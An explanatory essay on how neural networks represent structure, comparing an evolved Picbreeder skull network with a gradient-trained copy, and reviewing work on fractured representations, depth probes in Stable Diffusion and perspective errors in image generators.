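Each network draws only one picture, pixel by pixel. It takes a pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance d from the centre, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Every neuron inside the network also produces one number per pixel, so researchers can display its activity as a picture and see how the network builds up the skull.

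The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose favourites from 15 pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next 15 by randomly altering the weights of the networks that generated the favourites and occasionally adding neurons. The site set no target. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a face.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layers but random weights. They trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to match the skull's colour at each pixel of a 256 × 256 image. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked the same as the original.

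In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons in that network correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the image match only in the final output.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth and changing another makes an eye wink, while the rest still looks like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull and almost always breaks its symmetry. A butterfly and an apple from the same website gave similar results. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem without affecting the fruit.

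### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job in different places, such as drawing the left and right sides of the skull. It is entangled because features that ought to vary independently change together. In the trained apple network, for instance, changing one weight alters both the size of the apple and its stem. The opposite is a unified and factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

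A small example shows why fracture can be invisible from outside. Suppose two networks must output |x|, the size of x without its sign. Both compute r = max(0, x), which is zero on the left, and l = max(0, −x), which is zero on the right. They combine them differently:

unified: output = k × (r + l)

fractured: output = a × r + b × l.

When k, a and b all equal 1, the two networks give the same output for every x. Suppose an engineer then trains both to output 1.1 times as much, using only positive values of x and changing only k, a and b. Training raises k to 1.1 in the unified network, which corrects the left side too. In the fractured network, it raises a but leaves b at 1 because l is zero throughout the new data, so the two sides no longer match.

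Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a similar test on the skull. They trained networks on only part of the picture, first to open the mouth and then to restore the original, and repeated this 30 times. The evolved network still drew a coherent face. The gradient-trained network's face steadily degraded, although the researchers had searched for the size and settings that helped such networks most.

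The evolved network's advantage disappeared when the new target was a large X painted across one side of the skull, a change unrelated to the structure of a face. Adding spare neurons to the evolved network also made it forget more. One objection is that the open-mouth pictures came from varying a weight in the evolved network, so it could easily produce them. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image editor to make a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The evolved network still forgot less, although some other edited targets worked less well.

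### How far the skull result carries

The result seems to hold even when neurons aren't inspected one by one. Kumar and colleagues re-expressed the trained network's activity along its main directions of variation, but it looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, and again the evolved skull changed sensibly while the trained one became distorted. Networks with a more conventional type of neuron were fractured too.

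A more serious objection is that the comparison is unfair. Breeding changes weights at random and keeps the offspring that people like, so it favours networks in which such changes produce recognisable pictures. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge this. Gradient descent rewards only the match with the target. Varying the weights therefore tests a property that only breeding selected for, which makes the trained network's failure less surprising. Still, two networks with the same output can differ greatly inside.

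The training task was also unusual. The network was given the correct colour for every pixel of the one picture it had to draw, so encoding the two sides separately carried no penalty. Encoding symmetry once is more useful for a generator that has to draw new faces. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but they left that experiment for later. They also avoid claiming that gradient descent always causes fracture.

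Their evidence from large models is suggestive but limited. They asked GPT-4o's image generator for an ape holding up a hand with an extra thumb, and all three pictures they published were wrong. The generator succeeded when they replaced "ape" with "man". They take this as a sign that the model has separate procedures for the two kinds of hand, but a single procedure could also fail on apes if the model had encoded ape hands poorly.

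Better performance doesn't show whether a network has learned the underlying structure either. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may have acquired one general procedure for adding, or may simply have had enough examples to cover each case separately, and its answers would be the same either way.

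Later experiments suggest that engineers can reduce fracture without giving up gradient descent. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and penalised activity that it could not compress:

total penalty = error in the picture + λ × error in the compression,

where λ sets how much regularity counts. In successful runs, the neurons of a network trained to draw the butterfly became noticeably more symmetric, though the results varied with the starting weights. The same method helped a small language-model-style network learn division in modular arithmetic. It solved at least 99% of unfamiliar problems after about 8,000 training steps instead of 98,000. That is better evidence of practical value than tidy pictures of neurons, but the task is still tiny.

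That paper and the skull experiment share two authors. A separate group, Do, Shah and colleagues, found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) that gradient descent could produce partly organised skull networks at certain depths and with certain sparse wirings. Their method removed neurons that duplicated others, cutting one network from 5,477 weights to 343. They scored each network by the share of its weights that they could change while a vision-language model still recognised the object. This score is imperfect because it also counts weights that have no visible effect.

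Searching for a fixed target may contribute more to fracture than gradient descent itself. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which the evolutionary algorithm had to match Picbreeder images without human guidance. It produced much larger networks than the originals, a possible sign of fracture. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the pictures. The skull network from this rerun was far less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but its weights did not control the eyes or mouth separately.

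Sheppard and colleagues consider the evidence on large language models mixed. Other researchers have found orderly internal structures for counting, colours and days of the week, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after prompt changes that preserved the meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of subjects with plenty of training data and fractured representations of other subjects.

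### Evidence of structure in larger generators

GANs trained on many faces do encode some properties of the whole face. A user can edit a StyleGAN face by adding a multiple of another list, v, to the face's own list of numbers, w:

new w = w + αv.

Raising α turns the head for one choice of v and widens the smile for another. The same v works on many different faces, which would be hard to explain if the generator had stored each face separately. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge such results but note that these controls still reflect biases in the training data. The controls also change a network's inputs or activity, whereas the skull experiment changed its weights.

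An editable direction can also leave part of the face unchanged. The first StyleGAN had encoded pose well enough to move most of the head together, but the teeth stayed in place.

In a diffusion model, researchers have looked for depth, meaning how far away each part of the scene appears to be. They used a linear probe, which tests whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activity can recover a property:

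estimate = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

The a's are the activity values at one place in the network. Researchers fit the w's on some examples and test them on others, without changing the network.

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, applied such probes to version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, which had learned from pictures and captions without any depth measurements. They generated 1,000 pictures and kept 617, then used other software to estimate the depth and outline the main object in each. They fitted the probes on 246 pictures and tested them on the remaining 371. To score the outlines, they calculated

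overlap = 2 × (pixels in both outlines) / (pixels in one + pixels in the other).

The probes worked early in the 15-step generation process. In one example, the probe located the main object by step 2, when a person would have seen mostly noise. In another, it recovered the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while ordinary depth software applied to the unfinished picture failed until step 11.

A probe with many weights may find a pattern by chance, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on an untrained copy of the network. The probes did much worse on that copy (first two rows of the table). The trained network's activity therefore contained information about depth that did not come from the probes.

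| Comparison | Overlap for the main object (higher is better) | Typical depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network, last step | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Probe on an untrained network, best result | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Picture after the researchers changed the activity, against the intended layout | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Original picture, against the intended layout | 0.46 | 1.02 |

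A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information it finds. A probe could recover the right number from the activity of the vision-language model that miscounted animals' legs. To test whether Stable Diffusion used its representation, Chen and colleagues altered the activity during the first few steps until the probe indicated an object in a new position, 90 to 120 pixels away in each direction. With the same prompt and starting noise, the finished pictures moved towards the intended layout, as the last two rows show. A similar change to the depth representation also worked. This is good evidence that the representations helped to determine the picture.

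A successful probe does not show that a representation is unified either. In the |x| example, a probe that adds r and l recovers |x| perfectly from the fractured network. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that the network encodes in a more complicated form.

Chen and colleagues discarded about 10% of the pictures, those that were visibly corrupted, because the depth software might have misread them. The results therefore show little about what happens inside the network when a picture goes badly wrong.

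### Scenes that break the rules of perspective

Perspective is a demanding test of structure because it links distant parts of a picture. A simple camera places a point at position (X, Y, Z) in the world, where Z is its distance in front of the camera, at (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the picture, where f depends on the lens. Follow a straight line that recedes in the direction (A, B, C), and its position in the picture approaches

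(fA/C, fB/C).

A line's vanishing point does not depend on where the line starts, so all lines that are parallel in the world converge on the same vanishing point in the picture. Similarly, if there is one light source, straight lines drawn from points on an object's shadow through the points that cast them must all meet at a single point in the picture.

Even a small error breaks these rules. If the top of a wall is tilted one degree from its correct angle, it is out of place by about 9 pixels after 500 pixels. A generator must therefore coordinate fine details over long distances, as it must for the reflections in two eyes.

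In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* (2023), Sarkar, Mai and colleagues tested whether generators can do this. They collected 525,000 photographs of rooms and outdoor scenes, captioned them automatically and generated matching pictures from the captions. Most of the work used the generator Kandinsky 3. They trained a classifier to tell real pictures from generated ones by their pixels, and selected the pictures on which it was uncertain or wrong, so that obvious flaws in texture or colour could not explain the results.

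Three further classifiers received only geometric information about the pictures. One used the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines in the scene, and the third an estimate of how each part of the picture was oriented towards the camera. Across the tests, their AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On the pictures where the pixel classifier scored 0.51, the straight-line classifier scored 0.82 for indoor scenes and the orientation classifier scored 0.84 for outdoor scenes. The classifiers trained on Kandinsky's pictures also worked on those from DALL·E 3, Adobe Firefly, Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-α, but not on those from DeepFloyd.

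The generated scenes clearly differed from the photographs in their geometry, but some of those differences may not be errors. Some of the outdoor photographs came from a collection made for driving research. A generator that receives only a caption may produce a scene from a different viewpoint, and a classifier could detect that even if every line were correct. Sarkar and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that the classifiers still worked on recent photographs from social media and other sources. The researchers also mapped which areas influenced the classifiers, and their examples include real mistakes, such as two chairs whose shadows imply different light sources. Measuring directly how far supposedly parallel lines miss a common vanishing point would be more convincing.

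These findings are compatible with the depth probe results, because a generator can encode the layout of a room without encoding its perspective precisely. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the probe's depth map had only 16 × 16 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels of the picture. That is fine enough to show that a bed is in front of a wall, but far too coarse to show whether an edge is 9 pixels off.

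Sarkar and colleagues suspect that better perspective will require new designs, not just more training pictures. They tested only generators from 2023, so the study can't show whether the image and video models of late 2026 still make these errors. GPT-5's matching earrings suggest that newer generators are better at relating distant parts of a picture. But earrings need only look alike, while shadows must agree with the position of a light. Video would need a further test of whether the geometry stays consistent as the camera moves.

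### What an error can reveal

In the depth experiment, changing an internal representation of the scene moved objects in the picture. This is evidence that generators learn more than surface statistics, meaning which colours and textures tend to occur together, although some people take errors like these as proof that they learn nothing more. Generators may still have learned only surface statistics for light and perspective. It would be evidence against this if researchers found internal activity that encoded the position of a lamp, and changing it moved every shadow in the room consistently.

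Another view is that errors are gaps in knowledge that is otherwise structured. A generator might encode the room and the lamp but have had too little training on one kind of shadow. This fits the evidence on pose and coarse depth fairly well, and weak training pressure or a preference for simple cues could explain why generators learn fine relations less well. If this view is right, correcting one gap should often help with related cases. If engineers trained a generator on correct shadows of chairs until it drew them well, but the shadows of tables and people remained just as bad, that would suggest it had learned separate habits for separate objects. The failure with the ape's thumb is slight evidence of such separate habits.

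A more cautious view is that errors in a picture reveal little until someone looks inside the network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) formally states the underlying point that two representations can agree on everything an observer has measured and still respond differently when someone intervenes. The two skulls are a clear example.

However, the skulls show only that a correct picture is weak evidence, and an error can be more informative. A network that computed both eyes from |x| and y alone could not draw them in different colours, so a mismatched pair would show that the network does not work this way. It would not show whether the network lacked a shared representation of the eyes or had one and failed to use it. The cautious position would look too pessimistic if errors reliably predicted what researchers later found inside the network. Researchers could test this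 by training several hundred small generators, ranking them by their errors on unfamiliar objects, and checking whether the ranking matched what they found by probing the networks and changing their weights.
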